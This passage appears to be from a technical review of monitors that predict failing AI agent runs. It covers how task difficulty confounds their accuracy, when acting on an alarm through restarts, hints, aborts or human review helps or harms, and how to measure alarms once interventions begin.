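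Early failures were easier to detect in weaker models. On LiveClawBench, the weakest of the 17 models had a within-task AUROC of 0.832, while the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. The per-model figures are noisy because there are only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 59 per model. But the correlation between AUROC and capability was fairly strong (−0.66), and the Llama models showed the same pattern. An alarm that detects bad runs by today's agents may therefore become less able to detect them as agents improve.

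### The same effect in mathematics and medicine

Bulut found a similar gap in the written reasoning of models solving mathematics problems. On 192,315 solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1, scoring each solution by the success rate of other attempts at the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.873. This is within the range reported for published probes, even though the score uses nothing from the solution itself. Bulut then reconstructed one such probe, which reads a smaller model's hidden states after four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 across all problems together, but 0.496, about chance, when comparing solutions to the same problem.

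The gap is smaller, though still large, for a model's certainty about its next word. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on mathematics and science questions. Its main certainty measure ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 80% of the time when the answers were to different questions, and 58% when they were to the same question. Information about the question appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about the answer was concentrated near the end.

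Medical researchers have made the same mistake with patients instead of tasks. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) reviews algorithms that monitor mental wellbeing, for example from phone data. About 77% of the literature compared these algorithms with baselines that ignored each patient's usual state. A patient who is usually depressed will probably be depressed next week, and an algorithm can predict that without detecting any change.

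### Signals that do come from the run

Some signals can still tell correct runs from incorrect ones when the task is the same. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed a small model on logic puzzles, using only the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. Given one correct and one incorrect answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. This result comes from 73 pairs, and the same test was inconclusive on school mathematics and on another version of the model.

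For agents, most of the evidence suggests that the signal appears later in the run. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. Of 2,286 model-task pairs with three runs each, 515 had mixed outcomes. Compared with failed runs, successful runs used a set of tools closer to the set used in other successful runs. But the difference was undetectable in the first half of the run and became significant only at the 75% point.

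Failures may still be decided earlier than that. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent many times from intermediate steps of 47 failed runs. The share of restarts that succeeded estimates the chance of success from each step. The largest drop came a median of 28% of the way through the run, often when the agent had only read a file and drawn the wrong conclusion. Even this method can't reliably locate the exact step, but it suggests that attempts at the same task can diverge well before most monitors detect it.

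The divergence is hard to see in the transcript. Four language models that read the failed runs identified the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers, and two of them also reported mistakes in 8 out of 10 successful runs. The method is useful for research, but measuring one run took 331 restarts on average, which is far too many for a monitor.

The FailFast monitor is a harder case to judge. Wang and colleagues trained it partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, which should discourage it from relying on difficulty. However, its published precision is pooled over tasks. The researchers also measured its coverage after removing parts of its input:

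| | Full input | Without recent steps | Without the task description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, 5% budget | 30.5% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 25% budget | 68.3% | 56.3% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 5% budget | 39.8% | 39.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 25% budget | 69.1% | 62.9% | 67.2% |

In most cases the recent steps matter more than the task description, which suggests that FailFast responds to the run. The exception is the strictest alarm on Qwen3.5-9B, where removing the recent steps barely changed coverage. That alarm may mostly detect hard tasks and long runs. The test can't determine whether the alarms respond to the run or only to the task's difficulty, because recent steps also contain clues about how hard the task is.

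### Rare alarms and near-chance averages

A within-task AUROC close to 0.5 does not rule out an alarm that fires rarely but reliably. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about average accuracy, using two attacks that try to tell whether a person's data was used to train a model. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only attack A seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

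A within-task AUROC close to ½ does not rule out an alarm that fires rarely but reliably. A single alarm that catches a fraction c of failures and flags a fraction f of successes has an AUROC of ½ + ½ (c − f). On SWE-agent, the within-task AUROC at turn 5 was 0.543. A monitor that caught 8.6% of the failures, flagged no successes and ranked all other runs at random would get the same figure.

The null results are also compatible with a rare alarm that works within tasks. The hidden-state study on Laguna-XS.2 could rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more. If the turn-5 alarm had the same coverage and false-positive rate within tasks as it has overall, its AUROC would be 0.557, only just above that limit. The study could easily have missed an alarm that fired half as often.

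Bulut found a signal concentrated in a few problems. Probes trained separately for each problem had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 on three of the 22 problems, while the average over all problems was close to chance. In two of the three, the failed solutions were much shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. These three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so an alarm for them would have very low coverage. It might also be imprecise, since only 11% of the attempts at these problems failed.

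### Comparing flagged and unflagged attempts

The direct test is to compare the failure rate of flagged runs with that of unflagged attempts at the same task by the same model. Suppose the turn-5 alarm's 40 flagged runs came from ten tasks, five hard and five of medium difficulty, with ten attempts each:

| | Flagged runs | Failed | Unflagged attempts | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hard tasks | 30 | 29 (97%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
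| Five medium tasks | 10 | 7 (70%) | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Total | 40 | 36 (90%) | 60 | 34 (57%) |

The totals exaggerate the alarm's value, because most flagged runs come from hard tasks and most unflagged ones from medium tasks. A fair comparison applies each task's unflagged failure rate to its flagged runs:

expected failures = Σ (flagged runs of the task × failure rate of its unflagged attempts).

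If we assume for simplicity that the five tasks in each row are equally hard, difficulty alone would produce 30 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.40 = 31 failures among the 40 flagged runs, a rate of 78%. The actual rate is 90%. Of the 60 points between the 30% base rate and the alarm's 90%, about 48 come from the choice of tasks and 12 from the run.

The comparison should include only attempts still in progress at turn 5, because of the immortal time problem described earlier. It has to leave out tasks in which every attempt is flagged, and analysts should report how many flagged runs this excludes. In the example that opened this section, it would exclude all 40. To check whether a difference such as 36 against 31 could be luck, an analyst can shuffle the outcomes among the attempts at each task many times and count how often the flagged runs do at least as badly.

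Many tasks add nothing to the test because the agent always succeeds or always fails on them. The agent that Shen and colleagues used solved 77 of 150 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none, which leaves 45 with mixed outcomes. Large collections still have enough mixed tasks. Laguna-XS.2 had both outcomes on 203 tasks with ten attempts each, so an alarm that flagged 4% of those runs would go off about 81 times. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues summarise their monitors by AUROC, which doesn't give the failure rate among such rare alarms.

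### Decisions that need only the difficulty

Many useful decisions are about the task rather than a particular attempt. An operator can use a difficulty estimate to choose a stronger model, send the task to a person from the start, or decide how many attempts to allow. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, argue for making such estimates before using any computation on the task. They also warn that a predictor can have a high AUROC for outcomes and still estimate the difficulty of individual tasks poorly.

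Zhou and colleagues used early certainty to decide how many answers to generate. For each question, their method generated answers until 32 had started with high certainty or the total reached 256. Compared with always generating 256 and taking the most common answer, this used 82% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.4%. Giving more weight to answers that ended with high certainty raised accuracy to 79.5%.

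Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two kinds of decision by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each step, a policy picked an unsolved task, drew one of its recorded runs at random and subtracted that run's tokens from the budget. The aim was to solve as many tasks as possible. With 2 million tokens, a policy that took Qwen3.6-35B's 500 tasks in turn solved 53. A policy that favoured tasks with a high estimated success rate per token, starting from another model's results, solved 162. A policy given the true success rates solved 173.

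Stopping runs early was much less effective. In a test on 250 of Laguna-XS.2's tasks, the researchers let the Automata monitor stop runs at turn 5. Without difficulty estimates, the monitor-based policy solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks by difficulty, and no more than taking them in turn. Adding the monitor to the difficulty-based policy led to 0.6 to 4.2 fewer solved tasks, a difference within the range of chance.

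The researchers then simulated better monitors to see when stopping runs would start to help. Stopping helped once within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. If the monitor's mistakes fell mainly on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor brought no benefit until the budget reached 25 million tokens. One likely reason is that a tight budget goes mostly to tasks the agent usually solves, so there are few failing runs to stop.

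These thresholds come from replays, not live agents, and the difficulty-based policies were given each task's average token use in advance. The thresholds are also a poor way to judge an alarm that rarely fires. An alarm that caught 5% of failures within each task and never flagged a success would have an AUROC of 0.525, far below 0.84. Stopping the runs it flagged would save few tokens but lose no successes, whereas a less precise monitor with the same AUROC could stop runs that would have succeeded.

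The table shows which signal each decision needs.

| Decision | Signal needed |
|---|---|
| Use another model or a person from the start | Difficulty |
| Choose how many attempts to make | Difficulty |
| Give up on the task | Difficulty |
| Stop this attempt and try again with the same model | Run |
| Return to an earlier step of this attempt | Run, including where it went wrong |

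## When acting on a flagged run helps

An intervention can rescue a failing run, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded. A restarted coding agent may miss a fix that it was about to find on its first attempt, and an agent that receives a warning may drop a correct answer. Whether to act on an alarm depends on the alarm's precision and on how often intervening rescues failing runs and ruins ones that would have succeeded.

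### The break-even rule

Let q be the precision of the alarm. The recovery rate r is the share of flagged runs heading for failure that succeed after an intervention. The disruption rate d is the share of flagged runs heading for success that fail after one. Intervening on n flagged runs changes the number of successes by

n × [qr − (1 − q)d].

This is positive when qr is greater than (1 − q)d, or equivalently when

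q > d / (r + d).

The right-hand side is the break-even precision, which is 50% when the intervention's recovery and disruption rates are equal and zero when the intervention never does harm.

Suppose r is 0.4 and d is 0.5 in the running example. The break-even precision is then 0.5 / 0.9, or 56%.

| Intervene on | Runs | Recovered | Disrupted | Net successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged by turn 5 | 40 | 14.4 | 2 | +12.4 |
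| Runs flagged by turn 10 | 90 | 28.8 | 9 | +19.8 |
| Runs flagged by turn 15 | 160 | 44.8 | 24 | +20.8 |
| All runs | 1,000 | 120 | 350 | −230 |

Coverage doesn't appear in the rule, so an alarm that misses 88% of failures can still be worth acting on. But coverage limits the total gain. The turn-5 alarm flags 36 failing runs, so even a perfect intervention could add at most 36 successes. With these rates, acting on the alarm raises the success rate from 70% to 71.2%.

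The 70 runs first flagged in turns 11 to 15 have a failure rate of 57%, just above break-even. Intervening on them recovers 16 runs and disrupts 15, a net gain of one success. If 35 of them had been heading for failure instead of 40, intervening would have caused a net loss of 3.5 successes, even though precision over all 160 flagged runs would still have been 67%. As with loosening a threshold, the benefit of acting on additional alarms depends on the failure rate among the newly flagged runs.

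The recovery rate may also fall as a run goes on, because less time remains to fix anything. If the rate fell to 0.3 in the last batch, intervening there would lose three successes.

Interventions also take time and money. If each one costs a fraction k of the value of a successful run, the rule becomes

q > (d + k) / (r + d).

With k = 0.1, the break-even failure rate rises to 67%. Alarms in turns 6 to 10 are still worth acting on, because 72% of the runs they flag fail, but alarms in turns 11 to 15 are not.

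### The intervention paradox

An accurate monitor can make an agent perform much worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a "critic" that estimates the probability of task failure after each step. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. They then let it intervene when its estimate exceeded 60%, up to three times per run.

The critic could either undo the agent's last action and let it try again (a rollback), or leave the action in place and warn the agent that it might lead to failure. The researchers tested four variants, using each intervention with the critic's raw scores and with calibrated ones. They ran the tests on HotPotQA, GAIA (questions for a general assistant that need web searches and other tools) and ALFWorld's household tasks.

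| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Change, best variant | Change, worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
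| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

No variant improved results on HotPotQA or GAIA, and even the best one lowered MiniMax's result on GAIA by 30 percentage points. The only statistically significant gain was Qwen's 2.8 percentage points on ALFWorld, where the agent nearly always failed anyway.

Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded almost at once. In one HotPotQA run, the agent had to name a Cantonese slang term for Westerners and correctly answered "gweilo". After three interventions, it gave the answer in Chinese characters, which counted as wrong. MiniMax often got stuck in repeated rollbacks and ran out of steps. The share of its HotPotQA runs with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

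Better prediction would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that if the critic had intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, the gains on HotPotQA would have been 4.0 to 7.7 points, because most of those runs still failed after the intervention. Running each task twice and picking the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points, although that also assumes a perfect judge.

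This critic intervened often, unlike a rare alarm. In one pass through the 100 HotPotQA tasks with Qwen-3-8B, it intervened at least three times on 78 tasks. The agent failed only 42 tasks without the critic, so even if all 42 were among those 78, the critic's precision would have been 54%.

Raising the threshold from the usual 60% to 90% did not help. The agent succeeded on 48% of tasks at 90%, compared with 51% at 60% and 57% without a critic. Success rates varied erratically between thresholds, from 43% to 54%, so chance probably explains some of the differences. More worryingly, intervening at random steps about as often as the critic did gave 49%, almost the same as the critic's 51%. One possible reason is that the AUROC of 0.94 pools steps from different tasks, so it may partly measure how hard each task is.

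### Recovery and disruption over all runs

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before anyone switches on a critic. The operator runs the same tasks with and without it and counts the outcomes that change. Let R be the share of all failing runs that the critic turns into successes, and D the share of all successful runs that it turns into failures. The critic helps if the base failure rate π satisfies

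π > D / (R + D).

In the 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, R was about 12% and D about 56%, so break-even was 82%. The agent failed 89% of the tasks, so the rule predicted a gain, and the full test confirmed it. The 82% is rough because an 11% success rate on 50 tasks means only five or six successes per pass.

R and D differ from r and d because they also count runs the critic left alone. If c is coverage, f is the false-positive rate and unflagged runs continue unchanged, then

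R = cr and D = fd.

The change in the success rate is therefore

πR − (1 − π)D = πcr − (1 − π)fd.

Dividing this by the share of runs with an alarm, πc + (1 − π)f, gives qr − (1 − q)d, the average gain per alarm. The two conditions are equivalent, with one written in terms of the base failure rate and the other in terms of precision.

For the turn-5 alarm, R is 0.12 × 0.4, or 4.8%, and D is 0.0057 × 0.5, or 0.29%. The break-even base failure rate is therefore 5.6%, far below the actual 30%. The alarm's precision is 90%, and the break-even precision is 56%. These two scales agree only when a critic flags every run, so the 82% from the ALFWorld pilot is not a precision that every alarm has to reach.

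Vasudev and colleagues advise choosing between finished runs, instead of intervening, when disruption exceeds recovery. They are comparing R and D. For the turn-5 alarm, R is about 17 times D, so their advice doesn't rule out acting on it. Comparing r and d instead would wrongly rule it out, because d is 0.5 and r is 0.4.

### Restarting coding agents

Wang and colleagues got better results by stopping coding agents after a FailFast alarm and restarting them. They tested two kinds of restart. A cold restart gives the same model the same task with no record of the first attempt. Their own method, RestartSmart, also starts a new conversation but saves the code changes from the stopped run, which the model can inspect, apply or ignore. The changes are not applied at first, and the instructions warn that they may be wrong.

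The agent restarts without the old conversation, because the researchers found that even a summary tied it to its earlier faulty reasoning. They also let the agent finish any edit in progress before stopping it. Stopping immediately raised the share of good runs that the restart ruined from 8.8% to 18.8% at the 25% false-alarm budget.

The table shows the results for 500 runs of Qwen3.6-27B, which solved 66.6% of its tasks without restarts. The counts and break-even figures are calculated from the published percentages.

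| | 10% budget: RestartSmart | 10% budget: cold restart | 25% budget: RestartSmart | 25% budget: cold restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs restarted | 109 | 109 | 194 | 194 |
| Failures fixed | 21 | 15 | 33 | 23 |
| Successes lost | 5 | 12 | 7 | 22 |
| Change in success rate | +3.2 points | +0.6 | +5.2 | +0.2 |
| Break-even precision | 36% | 65% | 23% | 58% |
| Actual precision | 70% | 70% | 59% | 59% |
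| Extra tokens | 30% | 18% | 44% | 18% |

Each pair of columns uses the same alarms, so the difference in results comes from the intervention. When the intervention kept the code changes, it fixed more failures and, more importantly, lost far fewer successes.

The table also shows why the failure rate of added alarms matters. Loosening the budget from 10% to 25% added 85 restarts, and 45% of those runs would have failed without a restart. That rate is above break-even for RestartSmart, which gained another 10 successes, but below break-even for a cold restart, which lost 2 successes.

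#### A cold restart as a test of the alarm

Cold restarts also help to answer the previous section's question of whether an alarm detects a bad run or a hard task. Suppose an alarm detects only difficulty and flags runs of a task that the agent fails with probability q. A fresh attempt also fails with probability q, regardless of how the first would have ended. Recovery is then 1 − q and disruption is q, which makes the break-even precision

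q / (1 − q + q) = q.

Precision is also q, so restarting gains nothing on average, however precise the alarm is.

The results for Qwen3.6-27B are close to this. At the 25% budget, 114 of the 194 flagged runs (59%) would have failed without a restart, and 113 of the cold restarts failed. At the 10% budget, the numbers were 76 and 73 out of 109. Most of FailFast's precision on this agent may therefore come from flagging hard tasks, although in samples this small, chance could hide a difference of several percentage points. On the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, cold restarts at the 10% budget reduced failures from 143 to 130 out of 167, so the alarm seems to contain more information about the run itself.

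Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' replays, in which stopping runs rarely helped, fit the same pattern.

#### How much coverage restarts need

Wang and colleagues did not test restarts at the 5% budget, because they judged that it stopped too few runs to be effective. That judgment is the best evidence here against alarms with very low coverage. At that budget, FailFast stops 67 runs, of which 51 would have failed. If RestartSmart fixed and broke the same shares of runs as at the 10% budget, it would gain about 12 successes, or 2.3 points, less than half the 5.2-point gain at the 25% budget. An alarm as rare as the turn-5 alarm would gain about 1 point. A test with 500 runs could easily miss an effect that small, since the confidence interval for the 3.2-point gain runs from 1.2 to 5.2.

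But more coverage did not help the other agents. Qwen3.5-9B gained 4.0 points at the 10% budget and 3.8 at the 25% budget, and Gemma4-31B gained 3.0 at both. For Qwen3.5-9B, the looser budget added 72 restarts, half of them on runs that would have succeeded anyway.

Higher coverage is therefore most useful when the intervention does little harm. If the break-even precision is 23%, an operator who acts only on alarms that are right 90% of the time misses many useful restarts. Ignoring the less reliable alarms does no harm when the intervention is a cold restart, and may even help. A very strict alarm might also flag mostly tasks the agent can't solve, in which case restarts would recover fewer runs than these estimates assume.

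### Hints and repairs

A hint changes a run less than a restart does, but it can still do harm. For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested SWE-PRM, a system in which a stronger model comments on the agent's mistakes as it works. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 4.2 points but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's by 3.2. Both changes are of borderline statistical significance.

SWE-PRM intervenes in every run, so its precision is the agent's base failure rate, which is 33% for Qwen3.6-27B. Its hints fixed 24 of that agent's 167 failures and broke 40 of its 333 successes. At those rates, intervening helps only if more than 46% of the runs would otherwise fail. The same hints might help if they went only to runs flagged by an alarm with 70% precision, provided that those runs respond to hints as the average run does.

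Dubey avoided disruption almost entirely by using an alarm with no false positives in the test. In a task where agents had to add up figures from several tools, a program recalculated the total and checked that the agent had made every required call. It flagged no correct runs. Dubey then returned 55 wrong runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and tried several ways of continuing:

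| Continuation | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Try again with no explanation | 16% |
| Ask the agent to use its calculator | 28% |
| Ask the agent to check its work | 36% |
| Describe the error with the figures | 36% |
| Name the failed check without figures | 45% |

Naming the failed check raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73% and was the only version that clearly beat a plain retry after correcting for the number of comparisons. Showing the agent the recalculated figures worked no better, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from giving it the answer.

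Such checks need a task with something exact to recalculate. They show that the disruption rate hardly matters when precision is very high, but they caught 96% of the failures here, so they are not evidence about low coverage. In a separate set of 25 live runs with deliberately introduced faults, a retry mostly helped when the agent had drifted from its goal. When a tool was broken, the retry fetched the same bad result.

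#### Errors that agents fix themselves

Sometimes no intervention is needed because the agent corrects its own error. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents fixed 725 of them without help. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although one took 78.

Waiting two or three steps after an alarm could therefore filter out many errors that don't need attention, but it would leave less time to act. A run can still fail after the agent corrects its errors. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, 18% of those in which they fixed some and 21% of those in which they fixed none. The study included no interventions, so it doesn't show whether waiting gives better results than acting at once. Waiting is a bad idea when the next action could be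 irreversible, such as deleting files.

### Stopping a run to save tokens

Aborting a run without restarting it can't raise the success rate. Recovery is 0 and disruption is 1, which puts break-even precision at 100%. The only benefit is the tokens and time saved. If stopping a run saves a fraction s of the value of a success, it pays when

q > 1 − s.

The turn-5 alarm has a precision of 90%, so aborting a flagged run is worthwhile if finishing it would cost more than a tenth of what a success is worth. Aborting therefore makes sense for long, expensive attempts at low-value tasks. An operator who can't tolerate many lost successes can cap their number, as Ruan and colleagues do with their gates.

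*BAGEN* (2026) tested stopping a run as soon as the agent itself predicts that it can't finish the task. Depending on the model, this saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

The possible savings depend on how much of a run remains after the alarm. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, measured this on 165 GAIA questions. Their system has one agent that directs the work, one that searches and one that runs calculations. Simple rules trigger a warning when the system repeats actions, finds nothing new, runs low on budget or gets a series of tool errors.

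Of the 165 runs, 67 ended without a usable answer, and 56 of these had at least one warning. On average, these 56 runs used 58.1% of their tokens after the first warning. According to the published counts, another 27 runs had warnings but still gave usable answers, so the warnings had a precision of 67% (56 of 83) and a coverage of 84% (56 of 67). Stopping every run at its first warning would have saved the tokens used after it, but lost 27 of the 98 usable answers. In a sample of 30 usable answers, only 12 were correct.

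The researchers then tried having the system change course after a warning instead of stopping. After a warning about repeated actions, it had to vary its searches, and after a warning about missing evidence, it had to open a source. They tested this on ten questions of medium difficulty. Eight runs gave usable answers, compared with 53 of 86 in the main experiment. In failed runs, the share of tokens spent after the first warning fell from 63.8% to 30.4%, but the second figure comes from a single run. Li, Yan and colleagues call the comparison "directional". It is too small to estimate a recovery or disruption rate, and the token share would also fall if the first warning came later.

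### Precision needed for different actions

The experiments on Qwen3.6-27B allow a direct comparison of four actions on one agent. The restart figures are from the 25% budget.

| Action | Recovery | Disruption | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart with earlier code changes | 29% | 9% | 23% |
| Hints from a stronger model | 14% | 12% | 46% |
| Cold restart | 20% | 28% | 58% |
| Abort | 0% | 100% | 100%, before savings |

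These figures don't account for the resources the action uses. They also come from different sets of runs, since all runs received hints but only flagged runs were restarted.

Extra logging doesn't change the run, so the alarm only needs to be precise enough to justify the storage. Logging can't prevent a failure, but it gives engineers a better record of what went wrong.

For human review, cost usually matters more than disruption. Suppose a reviewer rescues 60% of failing runs and harms none, and each review costs a tenth of the value of a success. Review is then worthwhile if the failure rate among flagged runs is above 0.1 / 0.6, or 17%. The rate is well above that for the turn-5 alarm and all the others up to turn 15.

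The precision needed to justify acting on a flag can be low. *Predicting scheduled hospital attendance with artificial intelligence* considers reminder calls to patients who are likely to miss an MRI scan. A missed appointment costs about £150, a call costs £6, and calls prevent about a third of missed appointments. A call is therefore worth making if the patient has more than about a 12% chance of not turning up. An alarm with 90% precision would leave out most of the patients worth calling.

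### Reviewers' time and alarm fatigue

Break-even precision assumes that someone can act on every alarm. If a team has time to review only 40 of 1,000 runs, flagging more runs helps only if the extra alarms are more likely to precede a failure than the ones the team already reviews. The relevant measure is then the failure rate among the 40 highest-ranked runs.

Hospitals face the same constraint. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tested a model that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients. When the model flagged 10% of patients, it found 52% of the deaths, and 55% of the flagged patients died. To find 90% of the deaths, it had to flag 37% of patients, and 26% of those died. In a second group of patients, finding 90% of the deaths meant flagging three quarters of the group, which the researchers considered impractical.

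Systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases but 29.6% of the other's. The paper also describes a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. An alarm that shows the reviewer what to check might help, as naming the failed check helped Dubey's agents.

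Too many alarms also make each review worse. According to *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, frequent false alarms cause "alarm fatigue", in which doctors lose trust in the alerts and stop responding. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar effect in people who supervise AI agents, who start approving by reflex after many requests. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer with an assumed rate of fatigue and found that sending every action for review let more dangerous actions through than sending about two thirds of them.

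Fatigue lowers the recovery rate for all alarms, including the good ones. In the running example, intervening on 160 runs gains 20.8 successes if the recovery rate stays at 0.4. If the extra work lowered the rate to 0.3, the gain would be 9.6, less than the 12.4 from the first 40 alarms alone. The two options break even at a recovery rate of about 0.33, so a fairly small loss of attention would make the rarer alarm better.

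### Decision-curve analysis

Medical researchers have a standard way to compare alarms by their consequences. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* points out that AUROC can't be used to decide whether a model is worth using, because there is no set value that counts as high enough. In *Decision Curve Analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) started instead from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. A patient whose threshold is 20% implicitly treats a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

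*Decision curve analysis revisited* defines the threshold probability as L / (L + P), where P is the benefit of treating someone with the disease and L is the harm of treating someone without it. The break-even rule for a flagged run has the same form, with P as the recovery rate and L as the disruption rate.

Written with the symbols for base failure rate, coverage and false-positive rate, the formula in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* is

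net benefit = πc − (1 − π)fw.

The weight w is the threshold probability expressed as odds, which for a flagged run is d / r. It is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a correct one. The formula multiplies the number of false alarms by w and subtracts the result from the number of correct alarms. With r = 0.4 and d = 0.5, w is 1.25. The turn-5 alarm raises 36 correct alarms and 4 false ones per 1,000 runs, so its net benefit is 36 − 4 × 1.25, or 31. Multiplying by the recovery rate gives 12.4 successes, as before.

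A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability. Here are four points from the curves for the running example, per 1,000 runs:

| Threshold probability | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Act on all runs | Act on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35 | 67.5 | 100 | 125 | 0 |
| 56% | 31 | 49.5 | 52 | −575 | 0 |
| 80% | 20 | 0 | −80 | −2,500 | 0 |
| 95% | −40 | −270 | −800 | −13,000 | 0 |

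At a threshold of 20%, it is best to intervene in every run, because 30% of all runs fail. At 80%, only the turn-5 alarm is useful, and at 95%, even acting on that alarm does more harm than good. The rare alarm is best for interventions that are helpful but fairly disruptive.

The curves assume that recovery and disruption rates are the same for every flagged run. An operator who has measured them separately for early and late alarms should use those rates instead.

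### Outcomes after an intervention

Once people act on an alarm, its apparent precision changes. Of the 40 runs flagged by turn 5, 36 would have failed. With r = 0.4, 21.6 of those still fail. Another 2 of the 4 runs that would have succeeded now fail too. The observed failure rate among flagged runs is

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)d = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 59%.

The drop from 90% to 59% is a sign that the intervention works, but someone looking at these results might conclude that the alarm had deteriorated. Apparent coverage also falls, from 12% to about 8%. If engineers retrain a monitor on these outcomes, it could learn to rate the most dangerous situations as fairly safe.

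A harmful intervention raises the observed failure rate among flagged runs. Suppose 30% of runs fail and an alarm goes off at random, so its true precision is 30%. If the intervention recovers 10% of failing runs but ruins 80% of successful ones, the observed failure rate is 83%, which makes a useless alarm look excellent. Aborting every flagged run and recording it as a failure would make any alarm look 100% precise.

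If r and d are known, the formula can be reversed to recover the true precision:

q = (observed failure rate − d) / (1 − r − d).

In the example, this is 0.09 / 0.1, or 90%. But dividing by 0.1 multiplies any error in the observed rate by ten. When r and d add up to 1, as they do for a cold restart after an alarm that detects only difficulty, the observed rate does not depend on the precision.

#### Silent operation and random withholding

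The simplest remedy is to start by recording the monitor's alarms without acting on them, letting every run finish on its own. This measures the true precision, coverage and false-positive rate. It doesn't measure recovery or disruption, and the figures go out of date when the agent or the tasks change.

Once interventions begin, the operator can withhold them from a random share of flagged runs. A computer should choose these runs at the moment of the alarm, so that nobody can pick the ones that look easiest to save. The failure rate among the untouched runs is the alarm's current precision, and the difference in failure rates between the two groups is the effect of intervening. In the running example, 90% of the untouched runs would fail compared with 59% of the others, a drop of 31 points. Over 40 flagged runs, that is the 12.4 extra successes calculated at the start.

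Withholding the intervention from a fifth of flagged runs would lose about 2.5 successes per 1,000 runs. Forty alarms are barely enough to measure the gain from intervening. With 20 runs in each group, the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 6 to 56 percentage points. Measuring the gain in the last batch of alarms, 1.4 successes per 100 interventions, would take nearly 20,000 flagged runs in each group, but an effect that small hardly matters to the decision.

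The comparison gives only the overall effect, because nobody knows which of the treated runs would have failed. In a test environment, researchers can get closer to r and d by copying a run at the alarm and continuing it with and without the intervention. They need several copies of each, because the outcome depends partly on luck. If a run has a 50% chance of success either way, an intervention that does nothing will seem to recover half of the failures and disrupt half of the successes. Dubey's plain retries, which recovered 16% of runs, are a control for this.

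Medicine treats such tests as a separate stage of research. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* recommends that clinical guidelines rely on studies of whether using a model improves patients' outcomes, and notes that some easy-to-use models have been recommended without adequate evaluation. The equivalent test for an agent monitor is to randomly withhold intervention from some flagged runs, but this isn't always acceptable. If a flagged run might delete a customer's data, the operator should intervene every time and estimate the alarm's precision in a copy of the system where the deletion does no harm.
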